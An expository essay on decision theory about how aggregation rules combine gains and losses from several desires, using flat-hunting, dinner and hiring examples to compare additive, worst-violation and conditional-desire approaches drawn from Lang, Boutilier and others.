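# Adding up gains and losses from several desires, and how the rule changes what an agent does

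## Desires as sources of gains and losses

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, an aggregation rule is a function that combines separate gains and losses into one evaluation of each option. An agent with a single desire doesn't need such a rule, because it takes an option that fulfils the desire, if there is one. Most agents have several desires, and most options fulfil only some of them. Their choices then depend on their rules as well as their desires, so two people who want the same things equally strongly may still choose differently.

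Someone choosing among the three flats on the market wants quiet, a short commute, a garden and a parking space. Utility is the number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. A lack of quiet would lower this person's utility by 5, a long commute by 3, the lack of a garden by 3 and the lack of parking by 2.

| Flat | What it lacks | Sum of losses | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | quiet | 5 | 5 |
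| B | short commute, garden | 6 | 3 |
| C | short commute, garden, parking | 8 | 3 |

The additive rule sums all gains and subtracts all losses, which puts A first, B second and C last. The worst-violation rule ranks options only by their largest single loss, so it rejects A. It also leaves B and C tied, although B has everything C has plus a parking space.

### Worlds, and why nobody lists them

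A world is a complete description of an outcome, specifying whether each statement relevant to the decision is true. The four statements about flats give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 worlds, and n yes-or-no statements give 2^n. These worlds may not all be available. In *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004) use a formula, separate from the agent's desires, to specify which worlds can occur. For this housing market, the formula would allow three of the sixteen. In *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, Lang (2003) insists on keeping desires and possibilities separate, because an agent that confuses what it wants with what is possible falls into wishful thinking.

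The direct way to record someone's preferences is to give every world a number, or to note for every pair of worlds which is better. With 20 statements, the first method takes 1,048,576 numbers and the second about a trillion entries. Lang describes a smaller problem that is still awkward, a menu of first course, main course, dessert and wine with six choices for each, which makes 6^4 = 1,296 combinations. A diner's taste in one part usually depends on the others, since people want one wine with fish and another with meat, so four separate rankings of six items are usually not enough.

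A list of desires avoids this problem because each desire covers many worlds at once. The wish for quiet alone separates eight of the sixteen worlds from the other eight. However, a list is not guaranteed to be short. Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that some rankings with a short description in one logical notation need an exponentially long one in another.

### Desires, conditions and strengths

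A desire is a statement that the agent wants to be true, together with a number, called its strength or weight, that measures how much it matters. A world fulfils the desire if the statement is true there and violates it if the statement is false. The gain is the utility the desire adds when fulfilled, and the loss is the utility it takes away when violated, written as a positive number. Treating fulfilment as all or nothing is a simplification. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also describe a graded version, in which the loss grows with the number of basic statements that would have to switch between true and false before the world fulfilled the desire.

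A conditional desire applies only when some condition holds. Suppose the flat-hunter wants a lift if the flat is on an upper floor. A fourth-floor flat with a lift fulfils this desire, and one without a lift violates it. The desire is inapplicable to a ground-floor flat, much as a bet on a race is off when the race does not take place.

The third case, where the desire does not apply, has to be kept separate when fulfilling a desire brings a gain. If the desire were instead written as an ordinary one, for the statement "the flat is on the ground floor or it has a lift", every ground-floor flat would fulfil it and so add a gain for a lift that nobody there needs. If desires bring only losses, the rewriting does not change the total, because a fulfilled desire and an inapplicable one both add nothing to it.

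A desire's polarity is the way its strength is divided between gain and loss. The term comes from van der Torre and Weydert's *Parameters for Utilitarian Desires in a Qualitative Decision Theory* (2001), which treats strength and polarity as separate settings of a desire. For example, a desire for quiet with strength 5 may produce only a loss (0 for a quiet flat, −5 for a noisy one), only a gain (+5 for a quiet flat, 0 for a noisy one), or some of each (such as +2 for a quiet flat, −3 for a noisy one).

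An aggregation rule takes all these amounts for one world and returns a single value or rank. Lang writes the general form with three functions:

u(w) = F1( F2(strengths of the desires w fulfils), F3(strengths of the desires w violates) )

The additive rule sums in F2 and F3 and subtracts in F1. The worst-violation rule ignores the fulfilled desires and takes the maximum over the violated ones, so high values now mean bad worlds. *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, by Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, uses only gains, so the utility of an option is the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies.

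### What a list of desires leaves open

A utility function assigns a number to every world. A preference relation carries less information, because it only records which worlds are at least as good as which others. The usual definition makes it reflexive (every world is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). It need not be complete, so some pairs of worlds may be unranked. This differs from a tie, where the agent considers both worlds equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who may be unable to rank losing the pyramids of Giza against losing the giant panda as a species.

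A list of desires without strengths also leaves some worlds incomparable. This problem arose in artificial intelligence with planning programs. A plan either achieved a goal or missed it, so the programs had no basis for choosing among plans that achieved only some of their goals. In response, *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defined a goal as a proposition that the agent prefers to its opposite, all else being equal.

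The last four words are essential. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) shows what follows without them. The desire for quiet then means that every quiet flat is at least as good as every noisy one, and the other desires work the same way. B is at least as good as A because B is quiet and A is not, but A is at least as good as B because A has the short commute, so the two tie. C is also at least as good as A because it is quiet, and A is at least as good as B, so C is at least as good as B even though C differs from B only in lacking more. All three flats therefore tie. In general, this reading separates worlds into only three grades: those that fulfil every desire, those that fulfil some, and those that fulfil none.

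With "all else being equal" restored, the desire for parking compares only flats that agree on everything else. B and C differ only in parking, so the desire ranks B above C. A differs from B in three respects and from C in all four, and the list of desires does not order either pair. Wellman and Doyle show that goals alone rank one world at least as high as another exactly when the first fulfils every goal that the second fulfils and the two agree on everything the goals leave out. The flat example has sixteen worlds, and this test orders 65 of the 120 pairs they form. With ten desires, it orders only about one pair in nine.

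To get a definite choice in every case, then, one must also specify how strong the desires are relative to each other and how they interact. The simplest way is to assign each goal a fixed amount of utility. Wellman and Doyle accept that this is consistent with their definition but think it goes far beyond what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. It commits the flat-hunter to valuing a parking space at 2 whether the commute is long or short, and someone who would drive only a long commute might well disagree.

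### Which rankings a rule can produce

Every complete ranking of a finite set of worlds fits some utility function. One such function assigns each world the number of worlds it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as every world that Y is at least as good as, so X's number is no smaller than Y's. If X is strictly better, its number is larger because it includes X and Y's does not. For the three flats, this gives A, B and C the numbers 3, 2 and 1 under the additive ranking, and 1, 3 and 3 under the worst-violation ranking.

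The additive agent and the worst-violation agent therefore both have utility functions, but their rules differ in which rankings they can produce from a given kind of list. With strengths 5, 3, 3 and 2, the additive rule sorts the sixteen worlds into ten grades, from a total loss of 0 to one of 13. The worst-violation rule sorts them into four, since the largest loss can only be 0, 2, 3 or 5. With four desires, the worst-violation rule can never produce more than five grades, while the additive rule can tell all sixteen worlds apart if the strengths are 1, 2, 4 and 8.

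The kind of statement on the list also matters. In an example from Wellman and Doyle, a person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. Adding up one desire about the raincoat and one about the rain cannot reproduce this ranking, because the raincoat would then contribute the same amount in any weather. Two conditional desires can reproduce it, one for wearing a raincoat in the rain and one against wearing it in dry weather. Another remedy is to look for the more basic desire behind the one about the raincoat, which is to be dry.

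Diaye and Schoch (2009), in *Preference as fulfilment of desires*, start with a complete ranking and a set of conditional desires, and characterise when the ranking has an additive representation over those desires. Their theorem requires the desires to be, roughly, logically independent of one another. They also prove that any given utility function for the ranking can be split into contributions from the desires in at most one way.

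### Four questions for any rule

Under the additive rule, many small losses can outweigh a large one. Flat B loses 3 twice, for a total of 6, while flat A loses 5 once, so A's commute and garden make up for its noise. Making up for a loss on one desire by fulfilling others is called compensation. Coste-Marquis and colleagues reserve ranked priorities for cases where compensation should not be possible. This may be the case for someone who cannot sleep in a noisy flat. For that person, the additive choice of A looks wrong however carefully one sets the other three numbers.

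Under the additive rule, the parking space separates B from C. Under the worst-violation rule, parking makes a difference only between flats that lack nothing else. All eight worlds without quiet tie at a loss of 5, so a noisy flat with a garden, a short commute and parking ranks no higher than a noisy flat with none of them. This is known as the drowning effect, in which one violated desire stops unrelated desires from counting. It is a serious defect in a rule meant to guide choice, and one reason for the interest in leximin, which compares violations at the highest priority level first and goes down a level only on a tie.

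The additive rule requires strengths on a common scale. Doubling all of them doesn't change the choice, but changing their proportions can. For example, if the loss for a noisy flat rises from 5 to 7, the additive choice moves from A to B, with a tie at 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reducing conflicting preferences to one dimension among the common ways of handling them, with money as the unit in cost-benefit analysis, and notes that people are often unsure or disagree about how to do this. The worst-violation rule requires only knowing which of two losses is larger, and it ranks the three flats the same way whether the loss for noise is 5, 7 or 500.

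Under the additive rule, an unconditional desire has the same effect on the ranking of worlds whether it gives a gain when satisfied or an equal loss when violated. If the flat-hunter counts only gains, A scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, B scores 5 + 2 = 7 and C scores 5, the same order as before. In general, let desire i have gain g_i and loss l_i. A world's total is then the sum of all the g_i, minus the sum of g_i + l_i over the desires that the world violates. The first sum is the same for every world, so the ranking depends only on the combined size g_i + l_i of each desire. This is why, as Lang observes, one may count violations alone when only differences in utility matter.

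The argument fails for conditional desires, because a desire whose condition is not met contributes neither g_i nor l_i. Suppose an agent has a desire of strength 4 for a lift if the flat is on an upper floor, and is comparing three flats that are otherwise alike. If the desire works purely by gain, a fourth-floor flat with a lift beats a ground-floor flat by 4, and a fourth-floor flat without a lift ties with the ground-floor flat. If it works purely by loss, the fourth-floor flat with a lift ties with the ground-floor flat, and the one without a lift falls 4 behind.

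## Dinner with conditional desires: building a utility function

In *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning*, Lang describes a guest who wants dessert and wants coffee at the end of a dinner, but wants no coffee if there are no cigarettes. Coffee, dessert and cigarettes can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible dinners. Most people could guess how the guest would rank several of them, but it is harder to find a formal rule that gives the same ranking.

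Wellman and Doyle's all-else-being-equal reading fails on the first two desires because it makes them contradict each other. Under this reading, the first desire makes coffee better than no coffee whenever two dinners are otherwise the same, including when neither has cigarettes. The second makes coffee worse in that case. Yet the guest's wishes are not odd, since the second desire is an exception to the first, which is general.

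### A general desire and its exception

*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) gives conditional desires a weaker meaning that allows exceptions. It assumes a complete ranking of worlds, with ties allowed. "If a, ideally b" then means that b is true in all the best worlds among those where a is true. An unconditional desire for b means that b is true in all the best worlds overall. A desire therefore constrains only which worlds in a group can be best, and the rest may come in any order.

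On this reading, the guest's first desire means that the best dinners all include coffee, and the second means that the best dinners without cigarettes all lack coffee. Both can be true only if the best dinners all include cigarettes. If one of the best dinners had no cigarettes, it would also be one of the best dinners without cigarettes, so it would lack coffee, which contradicts the first desire. So the guest ideally has cigarettes, even though none of the listed desires is for cigarettes. Similarly, Boutilier considers someone who ideally carries no umbrella but wants one if it rains, and derives that this person prefers dry weather.

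Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Boutilier imagines someone who prefers coffee, prefers tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, but late at night prefers coffee despite the wait. These three preferences are consistent in his logic. "If a, ideally b" and "if a, ideally not b" are inconsistent unless a is impossible. Often neither holds, because b is true in some of the best a-worlds and false in others. Boutilier then says that the agent tolerates both b and not b.

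Boutilier works out what an agent wants in its actual situation by taking the best of the worlds that fit the known facts. He applies this to a puzzle about obligation, which he treats as having the same logic. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. In the best worlds she buys the ticket and calls, so ideally she calls. If she has not bought the ticket, she doesn't call in the best remaining worlds.

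### How the desire for dessert drowns

Suppose the restaurant has no cigarettes, which leaves four possible dinners. The second desire requires the best of these four to lack coffee. The desire for dessert requires the best of all eight dinners to include dessert, but that dinner also includes cigarettes, so this requirement doesn't apply to any of the remaining four.

Lang points out that, under Boutilier's reading, a dinner with only dessert and a dinner with no coffee, cigarettes or dessert are incomparable. Rankings that satisfy all three desires can order them either way. One such ranking puts the dinner with coffee, cigarettes and dessert first, the dinner with none of them second, and the other six tied for last. The best dinner overall includes coffee and dessert, as the first and third desires require, and the best dinner without cigarettes lacks coffee, as the second requires. Yet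 without cigarettes and coffee, this guest would rather go without dessert. Moving the dessert-only dinner into second place reverses that preference and still satisfies all three desires.

The three desires also settle only seven of the 28 pairs that the eight dinners form, since the dinner with everything beats each of the others. In each of the remaining 21 pairs, either dinner can rank above the other in a ranking that satisfies the desires.

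Boutilier noticed a related problem with facts that seem irrelevant. Ideally, an agent should paint a blemished part. Once the agent learns that the part is going to a certain warehouse, that conclusion no longer follows, because the warehouse might be an unstated exception. Boutilier solves this with System Z, a method from research on default rules, which are rules such as "birds fly" that have exceptions. System Z ranks every world as high as the stated desires allow, so the agent paints the part wherever it is going.

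Boutilier also defends this assumption against a rival one. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, attach a degree to each conditional desire and let more specific desires override general ones. According to Boutilier, they hold that worlds should tend towards indifference unless a desire dictates otherwise, whereas in System Z they tend towards preference. He replies that his ranking has no neutral point for worlds to tend towards. He also argues that ranking some of the painted-part worlds below others by default would make the agent pursue a condition nobody had asked for.

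System Z does not rescue dessert, however. It sorts the eight dinners into three grades:

- The top grade contains only the dinner with coffee, cigarettes and dessert.
- The middle grade contains the other three dinners with cigarettes, and the two dinners with neither cigarettes nor coffee.
- The bottom grade contains the two dinners with coffee but no cigarettes.

Without cigarettes or coffee, a dinner with dessert and a dinner without it are both in the middle grade. System Z ranks these previously incomparable dinners equally, so the guest still has no reason to order dessert. Boutilier concedes that, in general, when one of two independent desires is violated, System Z lets the agent tolerate violating the other as well. This is called the drowning effect. In Lang's example, the lack of cigarettes should cancel only the desire for coffee, but it also cancels the desire for dessert.

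### Adding up the losses

Lang names two works that improve on this reading. His *Conditional Desires and Utilities* (1996) builds utility functions from desires. His 2002 work with Leendert van der Torre and Emil Weydert, on what they call utilitarian desires, adds up the gains and losses from all the desires in each world, so a desire affects every world in which it applies, including the mediocre ones.

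The dinner example shows why this helps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the desires bring only losses: 1 for going without coffee, 2 for having coffee without cigarettes, and 1 for going without dessert.

| Coffee | Cigarettes | Dessert | Losses | Utility by adding | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | none | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | −1 | 1 |
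| no | yes | no | 1 + 1 | −2 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 1 + 1 | −2 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 2 + 1 | −3 | 2 |

Without cigarettes, the guest does best with dessert and no coffee, at −1. Leaving out the dessert lowers this to −2. The guest loses 1 for having no coffee in both cases, so only the dessert affects the comparison. A fact that appears in none of the desires, such as rain outside, cannot change any total, so irrelevant facts also stop causing trouble.

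The worst-violation rule brings the drowning effect back. The last column gives a loss of 1 for both dinners without cigarettes or coffee, so both score −1 and dessert again makes no difference. This column sorts the eight dinners into exactly the three grades of System Z. Raising the loss for missing dessert to 3 would make dessert count, but every dinner without dessert would then have a largest loss of 3. If the kitchen had run out of dessert, the guest would no longer care whether coffee came with or without cigarettes.

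### Why the exception needs the larger loss

Let the losses be x for going without coffee, y for having coffee without cigarettes, and z for going without dessert. At a table without cigarettes, the guest must violate one of the first two desires, losing x by going without coffee or y by having it. The guest behaves as described only if y is greater than x. If the two are equal, coffee and no coffee tie, and the exception has no effect. Counting violated desires is the same as setting every loss to 1, so it produces this tie.

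Under the additive rule, a further exception does not always need a larger loss than the last. Boutilier's drinker wants coffee, wants none if there is a delay, and late at night wants coffee despite the delay. Suppose violating the first desire gives a loss of 1 and violating the second gives a loss of 2. When there is a delay late at night, having coffee gives a loss of 2, and not having it gives a loss of 1 plus the loss attached to the third desire. The third loss therefore only has to exceed 1, because going without coffee also violates the general desire for it. Under the worst-violation rule, the third loss would have to exceed 2.

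Narrowing the first desire to "coffee if there are cigarettes" would remove the need for a larger loss, but it would also change the guest's preferences. The first two desires would never apply to the same dinner, so any positive losses would work. But dessert without coffee or cigarettes would violate nothing and so would tie with the full dinner, whereas with the original list it is worse by 1. The original list, with the larger loss, is the better choice unless the guest stops caring about coffee when there are no cigarettes.

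### Many utility functions from one list

The guest never mentioned any numbers. Losses of 1, 2 and 1 fit the three desires, and so do 5, 6 and 40. Any x, y and z above zero will do, as long as y is greater than x. Each choice gives a different utility function:

u(w) = −x·[no coffee] − y·[coffee without cigarettes] − z·[no dessert]

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true of the dinner w, and 0 if it is false.

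This is why Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2002) use a set of "distinguished" utility functions rather than a single correct one. The agent's desires and knowledge together determine this set, and the preference relation is derived from it. For the dinner, a simple way to do this is to rank one world at least as high as another when every function of the form above does so.

By that test, the three desires settle 23 of the 28 pairs of dinners, while Boutilier's reading settled seven. Dessert now counts in every pair that differs only in dessert, since z is always positive. Two of the 23 pairs are ties, because cigarettes make no difference to a guest who isn't having coffee.

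The five open pairs all depend on how much dessert matters compared with coffee. In three of them, one dinner has coffee and cigarettes but no dessert, and the other has dessert but violates one of the two coffee desires. The other two pairs compare a dinner with coffee and dessert but no cigarettes to one with neither coffee nor dessert. A guest would face this last choice at a restaurant that has no cigarettes and sells coffee and dessert only as a set. With losses of 1, 2 and 1, buying the set and buying nothing both total −2. If the loss for missing dessert were 1.5, the set would score higher, at −2 compared with −2.5, and dessert would compensate for coffee that the guest did not want.

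When a desire is added to the list, a comparison that held in a ranking built this way may no longer hold. Before the guest mentions cigarettes, the only desire on the list concerns coffee and dessert, and a dinner with both is better than one with dessert alone, whether or not there is anything to smoke. Once the second desire is added, dessert alone is better if there are no cigarettes. Lang observes that this never happens with all-else-equal preferences but can happen with almost every other language in his survey. The all-else-equal reading is therefore more cautious, but it cannot treat a later statement as an exception to an earlier one.

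### Strength and lifting

Van der Torre and Weydert had already extended Lang's 1996 framework in *Parameters for Utilitarian Desires in a Qualitative Decision Theory*. They saw no agreement about which logical laws desires obey, unlike for default rules, so they made the differences adjustable. Each desire has a strength, a polarity and a setting they call lifting, and they regard all three as ways of representing different aspects of risk.

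Knowing how strong the desires are helps to rank pairs of dinners that a bare list of desires leaves open. If the guest says that dessert matters more than coffee, then z is greater than x, and the guest prefers a dinner with cigarettes and dessert to one with cigarettes and coffee. But an order of importance does not settle whether the guest would buy the set of coffee and dessert at a table without cigarettes, because that depends on how z compares with the difference y − x.

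Lifting is the step from the utilities of worlds to the utility of a statement. "The guest has coffee" is true of four of the eight dinners, with utilities 0, −1, −2 and −3, and we need to turn these into a single value before we can call coffee desirable. Three obvious candidates are the utility of the best world, the utility of the worst world and the average. The values below use losses of 1, 2 and 1, and the averages treat the four dinners with coffee as equally likely, and likewise the four without.

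| Statement | Best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| no coffee | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| dessert | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| no dessert | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Having dessert is better than not having it by best case, worst case and average. Coffee wins by its best case, loses by its worst case and ties on average, although the eight utilities don't change. Someone who judges by the best case hopes for cigarettes, while someone who judges by the worst case expects to have coffee without them. The average depends on how likely cigarettes are. If p is the probability that there are cigarettes, and we leave dessert aside, coffee has an expected loss of 2(1 − p) and no coffee has a loss of 1. Coffee is therefore the better choice when p is above one half.

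The choice of lifting also affects which utility functions fit the list. Boutilier's reading compares best cases and requires only that y be greater than x. Under the average with equal odds, the general desire for coffee also requires y to be less than 2x, so losses of 2 and 3 fit but losses of 1 and 2 just fail. A guest who compares worst cases could not sincerely state both desires about coffee. No losses fit under that rule, because the general desire requires x to be greater than y and the exception requires y to be greater than x.

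A stricter comparison requires every world where a statement is true to be better than every world where it is false. Boutilier reserves this comparison for things an agent wants at all costs. *If You're Happy, Then You Know It* (Azimipour and Naumov, 2021) uses it to define happiness. An agent is happy about something if the agent knows it is true, it could have been false, and the agent prefers every world where it is true to every world where it is false. By this standard, the guest could not be happy about dessert, because coffee with dessert but no cigarettes (−2) is worse than coffee and cigarettes without dessert (−1).

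The standard form of lifting in decision theory is expected utility, which weights each world by its probability. This requires numerical probabilities, which people seldom have for a dinner or a walk. Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) replaces them with rough grades. In the simplest version, a world is very undesirable, bearable or very desirable, and it is either a serious possibility or surprising to some degree. Under Pearl's cautious rule, a statement counts as very undesirable if it leaves a very undesirable world as a serious possibility.

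He illustrates this with the advice to take an umbrella when it is cloudy. Being in the rain without an umbrella is very undesirable, and every other outcome is bearable. When it is cloudy, rain is a serious possibility, so doing nothing counts as very undesirable and taking an umbrella counts as bearable. On a clear day rain would be surprising, so doing nothing is already bearable and the advice does not apply.

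### Desires that assume normal circumstances

Boutilier's best-case reading also goes wrong when it is cloudy. In the best cloudy worlds, it stays dry and the agent carries no umbrella, so an agent that aims for one of these worlds will leave the umbrella at home. Boutilier considers this the wrong goal if clouds usually bring rain. He therefore adds a second ranking of worlds, from most normal to most surprising, and bases the agent's goals on what it expects as well as on what it knows.

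He had also noticed that people take their expectations for granted when they say what they want. Someone who prefers to drive to work when it rains, and doesn't want an umbrella when driving, may still say "I want my umbrella if it's raining". Taken literally, this is false on his reading, because in this person's best rainy worlds they drive and have no umbrella. But they may say it because the car is usually unavailable, and mean "I want my umbrella if it's raining and I can't drive".

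*Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (Lang, van der Torre and Weydert, 2003) makes this unstated assumption part of the meaning of a desire. It uses the same two rankings as Boutilier, one for preference and one for normality. As Lang puts it, "I prefer b if a" holds when the most normal worlds with a and b are preferred to the most normal worlds with a but not b. The comparison leaves out improbable worlds, however good or bad they are.

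Lang tests Boutilier's reading on someone who would like a ticket to Rome, would like a ticket to Amsterdam, would not like to have both, and has neither. The reading cannot represent these desires together, because if all the best worlds include a ticket to Rome and all of them include a ticket to Amsterdam, then all of them include both. In Boutilier's logic, two desires under the same condition always combine into a desire for both things.

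Adding normality lets a person want a ticket to Rome and a ticket to Amsterdam without wanting both. Having no ticket is the most normal situation, having one is less normal, and having both is the least normal. The person likes having one ticket to either city best, then no ticket, then both. The desire for Rome holds if the most normal world with a Rome ticket is better than the most normal world without one. The first has only the Rome ticket and the second has no ticket, so the desire holds. The desire for Amsterdam holds for the same reason. The most normal world with both tickets is worse than the most normal world without both, which again has no ticket, so the person prefers not to have both.

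The comparison picks out the most normal worlds on each side separately. If it instead looked for the best of the most normal worlds overall, the only candidate would be the world with no tickets, and nobody could want anything they do not normally have.

The additive rule can represent this ranking. Suppose the traveller loses 1 for lacking a Rome ticket, 1 for lacking an Amsterdam ticket and 3 for having both. One ticket then comes to −1, no ticket to −2 and both to −3, which is the order the traveller wants. The problem arises in lifting by best cases, where having a Rome ticket ties with not having one, at −1 each, because the best world without Rome is a trip to Amsterdam. The 2003 reading instead compares one ticket, at −1, with none, at −2, and recovers the stated desire. In *Nonmonotonic desires*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade use possibility theory instead to treat the general case, where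 two things together may satisfy an agent less than either would alone.

Normality also explains some apparent changes of mind. In another of Lang's examples, a speaker choosing between Monday and Tuesday for a talk prefers Tuesday, then switches to Monday after learning that the pope will be visiting the laboratory that day and could attend. Lang gives the speaker one fixed ranking, from best to worst: Tuesday with the pope, Monday with the pope, Tuesday without him, Monday without him. Normally the pope attends neither talk, so the speaker prefers Tuesday. After the news, the choice is between Monday with the pope and Tuesday without him, and the speaker prefers Monday under the same ranking.

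## Hiring a team: adding up weighted goals

A department has five candidates, A to E, and can hire at most three of them. Lang uses this case to show the additive rule at work on weighted goals. A weighted goal is a statement with a number, which may be negative. The department has nine such goals:

| Goal | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| hire B or C | +5 | only B and C can teach logic |
| hire A or C | +6 | only A and C can teach databases |
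| hire both A and B | −3 | they would join the same group |
| hire both D and E | −3 | they would join the same group |
| hire D | +10 | the best candidate |
| hire E | +8 | the second best |
| hire A | +6 | the third best |
| hire B | +4 | the fourth best |
| hire C | +2 | the fifth best |

"Hire B or C" is also true of a team with both. A positive weight is a gain. A negative one is a loss, so the −3 for hiring both D and E amounts to a desire not to have both. The utility of a team w is

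u(w) = the sum of the weights of all goals that are true in w

For A, C and D this gives 5 + 6 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 29. There are 26 possible teams, counting the option of hiring nobody. No team of one or two scores more than 23, and the ten teams of three score as follows:

| Team | Utility |
|---|---|
| A, C, D | 29 |
| A, B, D | 28 |
| C, D, E | 28 |
| A, C, E | 27 |
| A, D, E | 27 |
| B, C, D | 27 |
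| A, B, E | 26 |
| B, C, E | 25 |
| B, D, E | 24 |
| A, B, C | 20 |

Lang's slides rank the team of C, D and E first, with a score of 31. That score omits the −3 penalty for hiring both D and E, which Lang does subtract for the team of A, D and E. With the penalty, C, D and E score 28, and the department should hire A, C and D instead.

### Goals that join two candidates

If the department looked only at individual merit, it would hire D, E and A. That team scores 27 because nobody on it can teach logic and because D and E overlap. D and E are the two best candidates on merit, but together they score 15, the lowest of all ten pairs. If the department could hire only one person, it should hire C, who is the weakest of the five on merit but scores 13 alone because C can teach both courses. C adds only 8 if the department has already hired B, 7 if it has hired A, and 2 if it has hired both.

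No set of weights on single candidates could produce this ranking. If the department has already chosen C and D, A is a better third hire than E, by 29 to 28. If it has chosen B and C, E is better than A, by 25 to 20. With one weight per candidate, the difference between the two teams would be A's weight minus E's weight in both cases, so A's weight would have to be both larger and smaller than E's. The same problem arose in the example of the person who wants a raincoat only in the rain.

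Goals that mention two candidates avoid this problem. "Hire A or C" adds its 6 only once, even if both are hired, so a second person who can teach databases adds nothing more for that goal. A goal of the form "hire both" changes the total only when both people are hired.

It also matters whether someone has one desire for two things or a separate desire for each. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex (2013), in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, compare a single demand for "a and b", with a penalty of 18 if violated, with separate demands for a, with a penalty of 8, and b, with a penalty of 10. Either way, a world with neither a nor b gets a penalty of 18. A world with only a gets a penalty of 10 under the separate demands but 18 under the joint one, because meeting half of the joint demand doesn't reduce its penalty.

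### Penalties and compensation

Uckelman and Endriss, in *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals*, trace weighted goals back to penalty logic, which Pinkas introduced in 1991. Penalty logic assigns a positive penalty to each statement, and a world's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the statements it makes false. It was originally meant to handle contradictory information by finding the set of statements to give up that has the lowest total penalty. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that the same sums can guide a decision, such as how to draw up a timetable.

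Their worked example can be read as a timetabling problem. Let a mean that a course runs, b that Beth teaches on it, and c that Carl does. The penalties are infinite for violating a, 10 for "b or c", 5 for "not b" and 7 for "not c". The course must run, somebody ought to teach it, and neither Beth nor Carl is keen to. If Beth teaches alone, the total penalty is 5. If Carl teaches alone, it is 7. If neither teaches, it is 10, and if both do, it is 5 + 7 = 12. Beth should therefore teach the course alone.

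The last two figures show compensation. Having a teacher matters more than either Beth's reluctance or Carl's, but less than the two combined, so sending no teacher is better than sending both. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues contrast this with ranked priorities, under which violating any number of statements at one level is more acceptable than violating one at a higher level. If "b or c" ranked above the other two statements, sending both teachers would be better than sending none. They describe the additive rule as utilitarian and ranked priorities as closer to egalitarian.

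Infinite penalties let an additive agent have some demands that nothing can outweigh. The flat-hunter who cannot sleep in a noisy flat could set the loss for noise to infinity, which rules out flat A and leaves B as the best, at 6. But if every flat on the market is noisy, they all have an infinite loss and tie, so the garden and the commute stop mattering. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues get the same result when they add an infinite penalty for "not a" to their example. Every choice then violates something inviolable, so all choices are equally good.

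A large finite loss usually works better. The other three losses in the flat example add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so any loss for noise above 8 ranks every quiet flat above every noisy one. Noisy flats can still be ranked by what else they lack. This works because the list of desires is short and fixed. With more desires, the small losses could again add up to more than the loss for noise, and the flat-hunter would have to raise it.

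### Which utility functions a sum can produce

Chevaleyre and colleagues asked which utility functions an agent can have if its goals must take a certain form. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues extended the answers in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (2009). Both works focus on adding up the weights, but Uckelman and colleagues note that an agent could also judge a world by the largest weight among the goals that world satisfies.

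Three of the classes need a definition:

- A utility function is modular if each statement adds a fixed amount, whatever else is true. In symbols, u(X ∪ Y) = u(X) + u(Y) − u(X ∩ Y) for any two teams X and Y.
- It is k-additive if the value of a team is the sum of contributions from the groups of at most k people within it. A modular function is 1-additive.
- It is monotone if making one more statement true never lowers the utility.

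The theorems match each class to a kind of goal. They allow a goal that is always true, which adds the same constant to every world.

| Kind of goal | Weights | Utility functions it produces |
|---|---|---|
| single statements and their negations | any | exactly the modular ones |
| "and" of at most k statements | any | exactly the k-additive ones |
| "and" of any number of statements | any | all |
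| any goal without "not" | positive | exactly those that are monotone and never negative |
| any goal | positive | exactly those that are never negative |

Goals of at most k statements produce the k-additive functions even if they use "or" and "not". The proof rewrites each such goal as a set of "and" goals, none with more statements than the original. "Hire B or C, +5" becomes three goals: B at +5, C at +5, and both at −5. A team with neither gets 0, a team with one gets 5, and a team with both gets 5 + 5 − 5 = 5, as before. Similarly, "A but not B" with weight x becomes A at x and "both A and B" at −x.

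Applying this procedure to the whole hiring list gives single weights of 12 for A, 9 for B, 13 for C, 10 for D and 8 for E. Four pairs have nonzero weights: −3 for A and B, −6 for A and C, −5 for B and C, and −3 for D and E. The department's utility function is therefore 2-additive. All the interactions are negative, so no two candidates are worth more together than the sum of what they are worth alone. This was hard to see in Lang's version of the list.

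There is only one way to write a given utility function with "and" goals, and we can find the weights by starting with single candidates and working up to larger groups. The weight of a single candidate is the value of hiring that person alone. The weight of a pair is the value of the pair minus its two single weights, which for D and E is 15 − 10 − 8 = −3. For a group of three or more, we take the group's value and subtract the weights of all the smaller groups within it. This procedure works for every utility function, so "and" goals can produce any utility function, although five candidates may need as many as 32 weights.

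The result about monotone functions has a less obvious consequence for the department. Its utility rises with every extra hire, if only by 1 when B joins A and C. The theorem then guarantees an equivalent list with only positive weights and without "not", even though Lang's list contains two penalties. To find it, drop the −3 for hiring both A and B, add a goal "hire A or B" at +3, and lower the weights of A and B by 3 each. Doing the same for D and E gives:

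- hire B or C +5, A or C +6, A or B +3, D or E +3
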